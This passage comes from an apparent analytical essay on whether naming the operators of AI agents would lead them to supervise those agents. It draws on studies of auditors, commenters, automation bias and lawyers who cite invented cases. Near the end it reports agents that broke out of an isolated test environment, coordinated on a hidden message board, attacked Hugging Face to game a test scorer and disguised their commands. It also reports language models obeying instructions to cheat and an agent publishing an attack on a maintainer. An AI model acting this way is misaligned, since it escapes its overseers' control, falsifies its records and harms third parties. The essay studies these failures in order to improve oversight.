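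A third possibility is that the British signature requirement never improved audits. Cunningham and colleagues can't choose between the other two explanations with their data, and this one is at least as plausible because the British studies disagree. The American comparison is better designed because both groups of companies were in the same country and under the same regulator. On balance, the audit evidence gives little reason to expect a large improvement from naming professionals who already answer to an employer and a regulator.

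A name may matter more when it could have consequences. Cunningham and colleagues found some reduction in abnormal accruals at companies with weak internal controls and at companies more likely to face lawsuits. However, they tested 11 characteristics of companies and auditors against several outcomes, so a few positive results could easily occur by chance.

Investors, the expected audience, also paid little attention. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Investors Care Who Led the Audit?* (2024) cites early studies that found no significant market reaction when the regulator posted the forms. Cunningham and colleagues cite research that found no reaction even when a company had changed its audit partner. They also cite an experiment in which people were less willing to invest in a company after learning that its audit partner had another client with faulty accounts. Investors may well care about a partner's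 record when shown it, but few seem to look for it.

### South Korea's real-name law

Online comments are closer to the harm Shambaugh suffered. In July 2007 South Korea began requiring websites with more than 300,000 visitors a day to verify the identity of anyone who posted, using their government-issued resident number. The law covered 37 sites at first, and 153 from 2009, when the threshold fell to 100,000 visitors. Sites could still show readers only a nickname, but the authorities could find out who had written a post, much as they could with a pseudonymous register of agents. Online libel was punishable by up to three years in prison or a fine of about $20,000.

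Cho and Kim (2012), in *Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors*, collected about two million posts from the political forum of a large Korean web portal, where people used nicknames. They counted posts containing any of 34 common swear words in the 60 days before and after the law took effect, and did the same for the summer of 2006. They also examined a newspaper's forum that had displayed real names all along. The table shows the share of posts with swear words.

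| Forum | Year | First 60 days | Next 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nicknames | 2007, when the law took effect | 5.16% | 3.71% |
| Nicknames | 2006 | 5.95% | 6.68% |
| Real names | 2007, when the law took effect | 4.66% | 4.71% |
| Real names | 2006 | 6.88% | 5.17% |

Swearing on the nickname forum fell by 1.45 percentage points when the law took effect, whereas it had risen by 0.73 points a year earlier. The difference of about 2.2 points is large for a forum where only one post in twenty contained a swear word. On the real-name forum, where the law changed nothing for users, swearing barely changed. Cho and Kim reasonably take this as a sign that identification made people more restrained.

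But the same subtraction gives a rise of almost 1.8 points in swearing on the real-name forum, because it had fallen by 1.71 points there in 2006 and barely changed in 2007. The law should not have affected that forum, so a swing this large makes the 2006 comparison an unreliable guide to what would have happened without the law. Using the real-name forum in 2007 as the comparison instead gives a smaller reduction of 1.5 points.

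It is also unclear whether individuals changed their behaviour. Of the 199 people who swore on the nickname forum in the month before the law, 31.7% did so again the following month, compared with an equivalent figure of 30.2% for 2006. People who posted once a month became less likely to swear again, while the heaviest users became more likely to. This was despite the share of heavy users' posts with swear words having halved. Some people may have sworn less often without stopping. Others may have left, since 31% of those who posted in the month before the law returned the next month, compared with 37% in 2006. If the rudest members left, the forum improved for its readers, but those members may be just as rude elsewhere.

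The longer-term figures look better, with swearing falling from 5.58% to 3.26% over six months. But monthly posts more than doubled during that period, which led up to a presidential election, so the later posts probably came from a different mix of people.

Most large Korean websites had already checked people's identity when they signed up, so existing members had nothing more to do when the law took effect in July 2007. The authorities could have traced many of them before then. If the law did reduce swearing, it may have done so mainly by making people aware that they could be traced.

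The Korea Communications Commission, the regulator, found a much smaller effect, a 0.9% reduction in malicious comments, according to a report quoted by Poynter (2012). Both results could be right, because the commission and Cho and Kim probably counted different things on different sites, and a comment can be malicious without containing swear words.

In August 2012 South Korea's Constitutional Court struck down the real-name law as a restriction on free speech. Infopackets' *'Real Name Only' Policy Killed in South Korea* reports that people who wanted to post abuse had moved to foreign sites, which the law didn't cover. The court also considered how such rules encourage identity theft, according to the Bangkok Post opinion piece *Push for online ID law a mistake*. That risk was realistic, since hackers had stolen the names, phone numbers and email addresses of about 35 million users of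 two Korean sites in July 2011. Index on Censorship's *South Korea plans to scrap real name system* (2011) reports that the government decided after the theft to abandon the system. A compulsory register of agents' operators would be a similar target, and people who didn't want to register could use services abroad.

### Stable nicknames and real names

The news site Huffington Post changed its rules for commenters twice, so comments made under traceable nicknames can be compared with comments made under displayed names. Moore, Fredheim and Wyss (2020), in *Deliberation and Identity Rules*, analysed 45 million comments from January 2013 to May 2015. At first, anyone could comment under a nickname and replace it at will. In December 2013 the site began requiring people to authenticate their accounts, though they could still show a nickname. In June 2014 it moved its comments to Facebook, where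 people appear under their real names.

Moore and colleagues used software to estimate the "cognitive complexity" of the comments from word choice, and treated it as a sign of reasoned discussion. It rose when people had to keep a stable nickname, then fell when their real names appeared, though it stayed above its original level. It should have been highest in the real-name period if showing a name to everyone were what made people behave well.

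A stable nickname probably helps because a commenter can't easily replace it. A banned commenter loses the account and any standing it had, and regular readers learn whom to ignore. Real names also let relatives and employers see who wrote a comment, which may make people more cautious but not more thoughtful. If so, registries that give operators a lasting pseudonym could get much of the benefit without exposing anyone to harassment.

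However, the evidence for that is weaker than 45 million comments might suggest, because they all come from one site that changed its rules twice. Moving to Facebook also changed the software and probably who commented. News topics changed too, and no similar site kept its old rules throughout for comparison. Complexity is also a poor measure of harm. MJ Rathbun's attack on Shambaugh, for example, was a fairly elaborate argument.

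People may even want their names on an attack. *Digital Social Norm Enforcement* (Rost, Stahel and Frey, 2016) examined 532,197 comments on 1,612 petitions on a German website and found that commenters who showed their names were more aggressive than those who hid them. The paper's explanation is that angry commenters believe they are defending a social norm against someone who has broken it, and expect approval from other supporters, which they can receive personally only if they are named.

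Commenters chose whether to show their names, so this was not a natural experiment. People who are proud of their anger are presumably more likely to sign their comments, so the study doesn't show that naming people makes them more aggressive. It does show that a name alone doesn't restrain people who expect approval. Some operators could expect it too. Rathbun's operator, for example, might have enjoyed getting credit from the commenters who took the agent's side.

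### When a name made a difference

The studies suggest that having to give their names changes people's conduct mainly when those who see the names can make them regret what they did. Investors rarely looked up audit partners, and the German petitioners' audience agreed with them. An operator's audience might be customers, an employer or other programmers. A developer who hopes to be hired by the projects their agent is bothering has a strong reason to care what the maintainers think, while someone who runs an agent as a prank may have none.

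The name also has to lead to some consequence. American accounting firms accepted Form AP, which names the partner who led an audit, largely because it added little legal risk. On the Huffington Post, a ban became a heavier penalty once users could no longer replace a banned account, even though readers still saw only a nickname.

Finally, naming people changes their conduct less when they already answer to someone. This is the most likely reason for the weak American and Dutch results, and it also fits the lack of change on the Korean forum that already used real names. An employee who runs agents for a company answers to someone, much as an audit partner does, but a hobbyist with an anonymous account has no supervisor.

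These conditions fit the results, but no study was designed to test them, and with so few cases another explanation would probably fit too. The results also come from people who controlled their own acts. An audit partner can reread the file before the report goes out, and a commenter can delete an insult before posting it. An operator may not get that chance, because an agent can write and publish an insult without asking anyone. A named operator may therefore want the agent to behave well and still fail to prevent misconduct.

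### Car owners who answer for other drivers

Traffic cameras are a closer comparison, because a car's owner sometimes has to answer for someone else's driving. Under New York State's law on red-light cameras, the camera photographs the number plate and the city charges the registered owner a penalty of up to $50, whoever was driving. An owner who lent the car to a friend still has to pay, but can sue the friend for the money. A rental company can pass the penalty on by identifying its customer, and an owner who had reported the car stolen has a defence. The law deliberately keeps the penalty mild by adding no points to the owner's licence and barring insurers from taking it into account.

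When a car is caught speeding in Britain, its registered keeper has to tell the police who was driving, and the driver gets the fine and penalty points. A keeper who fails to name the driver can face a heavier punishment than the one for speeding.

Either rule could apply to agents. Under New York's approach, the operator would pay for what the agent did and could then try to recover the money from a vendor, or from a stranger who had hijacked the agent. The British approach would work when somebody had borrowed an account, because the account holder could name the borrower. It would be useless if the agent had acted without instructions, because there would be nobody to name.

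Speed cameras seem to change how people drive. A 2010 review by Cecilia Wilson and colleagues for Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical and safety research, gathered 35 studies of them. The proportion of vehicles speeding fell by between 14% and 65% compared with roads without cameras. Crashes near cameras fell by between 8% and 49%, although the reviewers considered the studies moderate quality at best.

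That effect is much clearer than any in the studies of auditors or commenters, but registration is only part of the reason. A camera detects nearly every offence at its location, and a penalty usually follows. The person who pays is also usually the driver, who can slow down. The review doesn't separate these drivers from owners who had lent their cars, so it can't show whether lenders became more careful about whom they lent to.

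A car owner who wants to avoid fines for a friend's driving can warn the friend, ask for the money back or refuse to lend the car again. These measures work because the friend cares about money and the friendship. An agent doesn't care about either in the way a friend does, so its operator has to rely on instructions, technical limits and monitoring. In some respects this gives the operator more control than a car owner has, since few people would let a friend record every turn they made or fit a device that limited the car to 30 miles an hour. But the operator has to choose the limits in advance, and the record is useful only if the operator reads it.

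## Whether named people check what their machines do

An operator can be answerable for an agent and still not look at what it does. People who work with a usually reliable machine tend to accept its output without enough checking, a habit psychologists call automation bias. This habit weakens the link between an expected penalty and closer supervision. Naming operators increases the penalty they face for an incident without making an incident seem more likely, so someone who assumes the machine is right still sees no risk in leaving it alone.

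Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an omission error, people miss a problem because the machine didn't alert them to it. Ms Hall might not notice that her ticket-comparison agent is overloading a theatre's website because her dashboard shows no warning. In a commission error, people follow the machine's advice without checking it, or despite evidence that it is wrong. Ms Hall might approve the agent's plan to check prices every second even though the theatre asks visitors to its website not to.

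### Experiments with a flight simulator

Much of the early research used simulated flights. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target. They also had to press a button whenever a gauge went into the red or their aircraft passed a point on the map. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response.

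The aid did not warn students about six of the 100 events. Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18. For another six events, the aid recommended something that the instruments contradicted. On average, the students followed this bad advice 3.92 times out of six, although they knew that the instruments were always accurate and the aid wasn't.

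On average, they thought the aid gave correct advice 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. They may have followed it because that was easier than looking at the gauges while steering. The aid was also useful overall, since students who had it responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for the others. An operator who relies on an agent may likewise be better off on balance, especially if its mistakes harm other people instead.

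In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick used a simulated flight to test whether accountability reduces automation errors. They told some participants that they would have to answer for a particular aspect of their work. Those who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors than those who were not held accountable. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) had already studied accountability as a remedy in two groups.

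Whether named people check an agent's work depends partly on what they have to answer for. An employee whose manager asks only how much work the agent got through is accountable, but that kind of accountability discourages stopping to check.

The result was weaker among professionals. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues gave airline-style scenarios to trained pilots and found that making them accountable did not significantly change their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation, but careful pilots may be more inclined to feel accountable. Like audit partners, pilots already answer to an employer and a regulator, so an experimenter can add little accountability.

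A later experiment is more encouraging. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified friends and enemies in a simulated battle with the help of an aid that was either 60% or 80% reliable. Students with the less reliable aid made more mistakes, but this difference disappeared among those who were accountable.

None of these experiments used a language model, and they made checking unusually easy. A student could compare the aid with a gauge in about a second, whereas reading everything an agent did overnight might take an hour. Participants also knew that an experimenter was nearby and would be interested in their results. Wilkins writes in a thesis on the subject that surprisingly little research exists on accountability when people work with automation. The experiments show that accountability can make people check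 more, but they are a poor guide to how much more an agent's operator would check.

### Which kinds of accountability help

Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the wider research on accountability in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999). They concluded that people think most carefully when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to an audience that

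- has views they don't know,
- cares about accuracy,
- is interested in how they reach the decision rather than in a particular outcome,
- is reasonably well informed, and
- has a legitimate reason to ask.

People can save effort by telling an audience what it wants to hear, but if they don't know what that is, they have to work out what objections a critic might raise. Timing also matters. Psych Safety's *Accountability*, a summary of an earlier paper by Tetlock, explains that people who must account for a decision that has already gone badly tend to look for ways to defend it, and sometimes commit themselves further to a failing plan. Tetlock told Beck (2017) in an interview that accountability nearly always affects decisions, but that only carefully designed forms of it make people more self-critical.

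Being listed on a register of agents meets few of these conditions. The operator may hear nothing until the agent has done harm, and may then face questions from angry strangers who care only about the result. Operators in that position are likely to make excuses. MJ Rathbun's operator, for example, responded to the attack on Shambaugh with a denial and a conditional apology. A register would meet more of the conditions if operators had to describe in advance how they would supervise their agents, and knew that a competent inspector might later ask for the records.

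### Telling a machine to cheat

The operators discussed so far would prefer their agents to behave well but don't check. Some operators gain from an agent's misconduct and would rather not know the details. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) studies how people behave when a machine can cheat for them.

In the first study, 597 people took a standard test of honesty. A participant rolls a die in private, reports the number, and is paid one US cent per point reported. Over ten rolls, an honest person earns 35 cents on average, and somebody who always reports a six earns 60. One group reported their own rolls. The others had a machine report for them and instructed it in one of three ways. The table shows the share of participants who were completely honest.

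| Who reported | What the participant did | Completely honest |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Typed in each result | 95% |
| A machine following rules | Stated which number to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| A machine that learned from examples | Chose one of three sets of past reports, from honest to always reporting a six | About 50% |
| A machine with a goal | Turned a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

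In a second study, 801 people could choose whether to delegate. About half did so with each type of machine, and the share who were honest was nearly the same across types.

Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by how dishonest cheating feels. Writing "if I roll a one, report a six" forces people to recognise that they are asking for a lie. Turning a dial towards profit has the same effect on their pay but lets them avoid spelling out the lie. The dial also had seven settings, so if only the accuracy end counted as honest, somebody who turned it at random would be counted as honest about 14% of the time. This makes the result less striking than it first looks, but the main findings held when the researchers compared the numbers reported instead of sorting people into honest and dishonest.

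Most people give agents instructions in ordinary language, and doing so led to less cheating than using the dial. When 390 participants wrote instructions for the die-roll task, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some dishonesty, a similar share to that with explicit rules. Participants asked human and machine assistants to cheat about equally often. In a similar tax-reporting task, they intended machines to declare 82.9% of their income and humans 85.0%, a small but statistically significant difference.

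The assistants differed much more. Human assistants obeyed only about 25% to 40% of instructions to cheat fully, even though they lost money by refusing. The four language models obeyed about 95% of them in the die-roll task and 60% in the tax task. These models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, and newer ones may refuse more often. But the comparison suggests that an operator loses a restraint by replacing an employee with an agent. A dishonest manager has to find an employee who is willing to cheat, and the employee may later tell somebody. If an agent obeys, only the operator's own conscience or fear of the consequences can prevent the cheating.

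### Whether a name removes the cover of vague instructions

Köbis and colleagues didn't test whether naming the participants would make them more honest. Their explanation suggests it would help somewhat, because people avoid cheating partly so that others won't see them as dishonest. People also don't want to see themselves as dishonest, and a name on a register wouldn't affect that.

Even for the first part, observers need to see the instructions as well as the name. They will think badly of Ms Hall if they learn that she told her agent to lie about her age to get a student discount, but if they learn only that she asked for the lowest price, they can't tell whether she wanted the agent to lie. Real instructions can be just as evasive. Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* (2025) quotes a participant who told the machine to do what it thought was right,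 then added, "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad".

Naming the delegator would therefore probably do little to narrow the gap between explicit and vague instructions, unless whoever judged the delegator refused to accept vagueness as an excuse. Köbis and colleagues have some evidence that refusing would be fair. They asked a separate group what a machine would do after learning from each set of examples, and the most common answers were correct, so people who chose the dishonest examples could mostly have predicted the result. Ms Hall would lose much of her excuse if a court asked what a reasonable person would have expected instead of what she privately intended.

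That approach works less well when the result really was hard to predict. Even after Rathbun's operator published the agent's instructions, readers couldn't tell whether the operator had wanted a fight or just wanted to be left alone. Köbis and colleagues recommend avoiding interfaces that make it easy for people to claim ignorance. An agent platform could, for instance, have operators choose whether their agent may publish posts about named people, which would make them think about the question and put their answer on record.

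### Lawyers who cite invented cases

Lawyers provide the closest test outside the laboratory of whether named people check a machine's work. A lawyer in the United States signs each court filing and is responsible for its contents. Language models sometimes invent court decisions, but a lawyer can check within minutes whether a decision exists by looking it up in a legal database. Judges can fine lawyers who cite invented decisions.

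The first famous case was *Mata v. Avianca* in 2023. Two New York lawyers used ChatGPT to research a passenger's injury claim against an airline and cited at least six decisions that didn't exist. When the court questioned the decisions, the lawyers submitted supposed copies, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to every judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. The case was reported around the world, and Willison recalled in May 2025 that he had expected it to "inoculate" lawyers against the same mistake.

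Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, lists decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on invented material, along with some in which AI use was only alleged. It grew from 116 cases when Willison wrote to 712 in December 2025, when Charlotin was finding five or six new cases a day, according to Ochsner in *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*. Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, reports 1,455 cases by 17 May 2026 and 2,334 by late November.

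Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, downloaded the database on 12 October and counted 1,492 American cases, of which 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. The lawyers' cases rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024 and 207 in 2025, and there were already 361 for 2026. In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, wrote that the problem "shows no sign of abating" despite news stories, training courses and pleas from judges.

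### What the lawyers paid

The usual penalty is modest. Vaquill found a dollar figure in only 158 of the 587 cases involving American lawyers, and the median was $3,000. In 116 cases the lawyer received a professional sanction. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a lawyer who had Claude, Anthropic's AI model, fix invented quotations and then filed the result without reviewing it. The judge fined him $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course, but granted part of his motion. Charlotin told AFP that some lawyers win despite the invented material because they were right about the law.

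Some penalties are much heavier. In an Oregon case, *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, they totaled $110,204.38, the largest amount Vaquill found for an American lawyer. Law360 reports that a federal judge barred a California lawyer from a Massachusetts insurance case over inaccurate and fictitious citations in three filings, and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs. In June 2026 another federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, fined lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from appearing before it for six months.

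On 24 November 2026 the Supreme Court of Ohio indefinitely suspended a Cleveland lawyer who had cited four invented cases in a lawsuit against the city. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) reports that a federal court gave her time to produce the cases, but she submitted 1,395 pages of other decisions and admitted only under questioning that she couldn't find the four. The federal court fined her $7,500. She also owed more than $647,000 in judgments, including $625,000 for malpractice in a dispute over a roof, and had neglected other clients, so the invented cases alone might well have led to a lighter punishment.

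In Becker's model, the typical fine adds little to the expected cost of not checking. If an unchecked brief has a 5% chance of leading to a $3,000 penalty, the expected cost is $150. Many American lawyers charge more than that for an hour, and checking every citation could take more than an hour. The risk to a lawyer's reputation and licence matters much more, so a lawyer who thought this through would probably check. But a lawyer who believes that the cases are real has no reason to think it through, and raising the fine to $30,000 would do little to deter somebody who puts the chance of an error at zero.

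*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes weak automation bias, in which people follow a machine without looking at readily available evidence, from strong automation bias, in which they follow it despite having seen contrary evidence. The paper likens the weak form to negligence. These lawyers show the weak form if they never looked up the citations, and a simple rule requiring them to open every case would fix most of the problem.

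### What the number of cases can't show

More lawyers are using AI, so the number of cases could rise even if lawyers were not becoming less careful. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier. People without lawyers are using it too. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) reports that Stanford researchers found signs of AI in more than a third of the year's civil lawsuits in two California counties, excluding debt collection. If AI-assisted filings have multiplied faster than recorded cases, the average one has become safer.

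Detection has also improved. Charlotin began collecting cases only in April 2025, so he may have missed some earlier ones. Since then, opposing lawyers have learned to look for invented citations, and Charlotin has built a tool that finds them automatically. But some errors have become harder to spot. Calvert (2026), in *A Ceaseless Struggle*, points out that AI tools also produce false quotations and misstatements of the law, which a reader won't discover just by confirming that a case exists.

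The biggest gap is that nobody counts the filings in which a lawyer used AI, checked the result and removed an invented case. The database leaves these out, so 587 failures don't show that professional accountability has no effect. Charlotin himself doesn't think the database's total is large, all things considered. American lawyers presumably file far more documents than people who represent themselves, yet they account for fewer of the cases. Training and fear of punishment may make lawyers more careful, or people without lawyers may rely on AI more heavily.

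The figures for 2026 have started to fall. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to 23 November. The recent numbers will probably rise as Charlotin finds older decisions. His total grew by 150 between 10 October and 23 November, and at most 117 of those can be fourth-quarter decisions, so at least 33 were older. There is no such fall in Britain. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases on 28 October, up from 76 eight weeks earlier.

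If the American decline is real, punishment may not be the reason. Charlotin mostly credits better models and tools. The evidence for steady improvement is mixed. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* tested free ChatGPT models and found that GPT-5.1 invented 6.57% of its citations, more than some older versions did, though much newer models have since come out. A lower overall total doesn't show which explanation is right, but one could test them by comparing lawyers with people who represent themselves. Better models should reduce errors in both groups, while fear of losing a licence should affect only the lawyers.

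### Lawyers who were caught and still didn't check

Stronger evidence about checking comes from some lawyers whose mistakes a judge or an opponent had already pointed out. By then they knew that the machine had been wrong, that others were watching and that a penalty was likely. Masnick (2026) describes lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group, who were caught citing invented cases and then filed a corrected brief that contained more of them. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a lawyer in a Delaware dispute responded to a complaint about invented quotations by removing the quotation marks but left in the false descriptions of the cases.

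These are extreme examples, and lawyers who quietly corrected an error don't make the news. But the examples fit Tetlock's account of people who must answer for a decision they have already made. The Mata lawyers defended their invented cases, and the Ohio lawyer buried hers under 1,395 pages. Exposure seems to have led them to protect themselves first, which is a reason to doubt that operators will start supervising an agent properly once complaints arrive.

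Courts have tried to change this by offering leniency to lawyers who admit their mistakes. The Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 in *Fletcher v. Experian* and wrote that it would probably have been more lenient if she had accepted responsibility and been more forthcoming. The Ninth Circuit made a similar remark when it suspended the lawyers in June. Such leniency limits the damage after a mistake, but it also gives lawyers slightly less reason to avoid making one.

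Courts can also ask lawyers directly whether they checked. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a change to one state's court rules that requires filings to include verification that the authorities they cite exist and that the citations are accurate. In effect, this makes lawyers answer for their process before anything has gone wrong, as Lerner and Tetlock's review recommends. The Fifth Circuit considered a certification rule and decided against it, and a lawyer could still sign without checking. But a lawyer who did so could no longer call the error an innocent oversight.

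Invented citations also harm people other than the lawyer who files them. AFP quotes a New York judge who complained that they waste the time and money of the court and the opposing party. The opposing lawyer has to search for a case that doesn't exist, much as an open-source maintainer has to review code that an agent's operator never read.

### How often users of coding agents look

Supervising an agent is harder than checking a brief. A lawyer has one finished document to check before filing, but someone using a coding agent may have to approve or reject dozens of file edits and commands in an afternoon. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for permission before most such actions. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users approved 93% of the requests, and warned that people who see so many stop paying close attention.

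The 93% approval rate doesn't show how many requests people read. If 93% of the proposed actions were sensible, a perfectly attentive user would also approve 93%. Measuring attention would require mixing harmful requests in with the ordinary ones and seeing how often users refused them, as Skitka did with bad advice in the flight simulator.

Users can also let the agent act without asking for approval. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The increase may reflect growing complacency, since people in the flight experiments also stopped looking when they had an aid.

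But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns (a turn is the work that follows one instruction), compared with about 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as people moving from approving each step to watching the work and intervening when something looks wrong. This is plausible, and it could be a better use of their attention, because a user who clicks "yes" forty times may notice less than one who reads a summary and stops the agent twice. The two groups may differ in other ways, though. People who find the agent unreliable probably stop using it before their 750th session, and those who remain may give it different tasks. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in showing that customers can safely give its agents more freedom.

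An interruption also requires somebody to be there, so it works for a programmer who is watching the screen but not for an operator like Rathbun's, who seldom looked.

Programmers' own accounts suggest that many don't check all the code AI writes for them, even though software projects normally record who submitted each change. In a survey of more than 1,100 developers that Sonar published in January 2026, 96% said they didn't fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly, but only 48% said they always checked it before submitting it. Sonar sells code-checking tools, so it benefits from publicising this gap, and developers may reasonably skip the check for a throwaway script.

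Most of these programmers also had something of their own at risk, because the user of a coding agent usually has to repair the damage if it deletes the wrong files or breaks a program. An operator whose agent sends requests to strangers' projects can more easily leave a mistake for others to fix, and so has less reason to watch the agent than the programmers who already let theirs run unchecked.

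## What an operator can foresee and prevent

Some operators fear the consequences of being named, read their agents' logs and still fail to prevent harm. Three obstacles can get in their way:

- **They can't predict the act.** Chocron and colleagues imagine a company that tells an agent to stop customers from cancelling. The agent finds that guilt-inducing messages work and escalates to harassment, which nobody at the company had thought of.
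- **They can't review the agent's actions fast enough.** An agent may take hundreds of actions while its operator reads one page of its log.
- **They can't see the harm, because it falls on strangers.** Ms Hall's ticket-comparison agent can report that it has collected every price while a theatre's booking page is down.

Each obstacle needs a different remedy. An operator who can't predict what an agent will do can limit what it is able to do. An operator who lacks time to review its actions can run it less often or automate the checks. If the harm falls on strangers, somebody has to tell the operator about it.

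### Reviewing 2,000 actions a day

If an agent takes 2,000 actions a day and a person needs 30 seconds to check each one, checking them all would take nearly 17 hours. A reviewer who worked for eight hours without a break would get through only 960. At $30 an hour, a full review would cost about $500 a day. In the earlier worked example, supervision saved an operator only $800 a month even when victims always traced and pursued the operator, so naming the operator would not come close to making a full review worthwhile.

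Checking a random sample takes less time. In an hour a day, a reviewer can check 120 actions, or 6% of the total. If the agent takes one harmful action that day, the sample has a 6% chance of including it. If 20 actions are harmful in the same way, the chance of catching at least one is about 71%. Sampling is therefore a reasonable way to discover repeated problems, such as checking prices too often. It would probably miss a single defamatory post, and even if a reviewer found the post, other people might already have read it.

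An operator can make better use of the reviewer's time by requiring approval only for actions that could easily hurt somebody, such as publishing, paying or writing to a stranger. If these make up 2% of the total, the reviewer has 40 to check, which takes 20 minutes. Under this rule, MJ Rathbun's operator would have seen its attack before anyone else did. The rule works less well when harm comes from many small actions that each look harmless, such as Ms Hall's price checks. She could set an hourly limit on those, which needs no reviewer.

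Companies that run thousands of agents use other AI systems to watch them. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) notes that organisations such as METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, have told Congress that many leading AI companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models under test, or on written instructions to restrain them. An automated monitor can read 2,000 actions in minutes, but it makes mistakes, and a person still has to decide how to respond to its alerts.

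Operators also give up some oversight on purpose. Arbel and colleagues point out that agents make countless decisions that no human reviews, and that this is the whole point of delegating to them. An operator who checked every decision might as well do much of the work personally.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI had far more money and expertise than Ms Hall, but it still lost control of its agents. In July 2026 the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI had developed and hosted the models and set the agents running, so it was developer, vendor and operator at once.

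OpenAI was using a set of exercises called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could break into software. The agents worked in an isolated environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet. OpenAI had removed the safeguards that normally stop its models from hacking, to measure their full ability. By accident, some of the exercises were impossible to solve as intended.

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating what the agents had done. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them later took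 part in the attack. One agent coordinated others, sending them hundreds of assignments.

Many of these agents had impossible exercises and were looking for a way to trick the automatic scorer. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) said that the agents were after the test solutions, and Hugging Face gave a similar explanation. Wijk and colleagues were probably better informed because they had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. On either account, nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and they joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks.

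The investigators also had too much material to review themselves. Reading 70,000 messages and files at 30 seconds each would take one person 583 hours, or about 73 working days, and the transcripts were extremely long as well. They had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable, and used roughly $400,000 worth of computing credits. Some of the records were also false. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, an agent had disguised some of its commands as others, though only on a small scale.

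However, a lack of reviewers doesn't fully explain why OpenAI missed the attack. In its later technical report, OpenAI says it ran the automatic reviewer from its commercial products on some of the agents' records. The reviewer would have flagged many of the dangerous actions, but the company had not used it during the tests. This later check may overstate how well the tool works, because the people running it knew what they were looking for. Even so, OpenAI could have reviewed at least some of this activity automatically.

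### The warnings OpenAI received

Agents had escaped from the isolated environment before July. The table gives the main events from OpenAI's technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Reached the internet through an internal software server and left one another notes on it | An internal team noticed some of this activity |
| 27 June | Probed OpenAI's research network | Staff on call investigated and advised that the test didn't have to stop |
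| 4–6 July | Made the software server crash, having already taken control of it | Took the server offline, revoked the agents' access and blocked the weaknesses it had found |
| 7–8 July | Found another way to the internet | Had resumed the tests on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems | Didn't notice |
| 19–20 July | Attacked OpenAI's own systems | Investigated an alert and stopped the tests |

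METR's investigators didn't examine the May incidents or OpenAI's response, so this history rests mainly on OpenAI's own account. Much of that account is embarrassing to the company, which makes it more believable, though it may leave things out. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered a quicker response, and that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents didn't grasp the significance of the message board in early July. Some employees knew about the board, but that knowledge hadn't reached the people who needed it.

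The alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all came from what the agents were doing to OpenAI's own systems, not from the damage at Hugging Face. Even a company with a professional security team was much better at noticing harm to itself than harm to others, and an operator watching a dashboard at home would presumably do worse.

### How the two investigations connected

Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion without knowing who was behind it, and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected.

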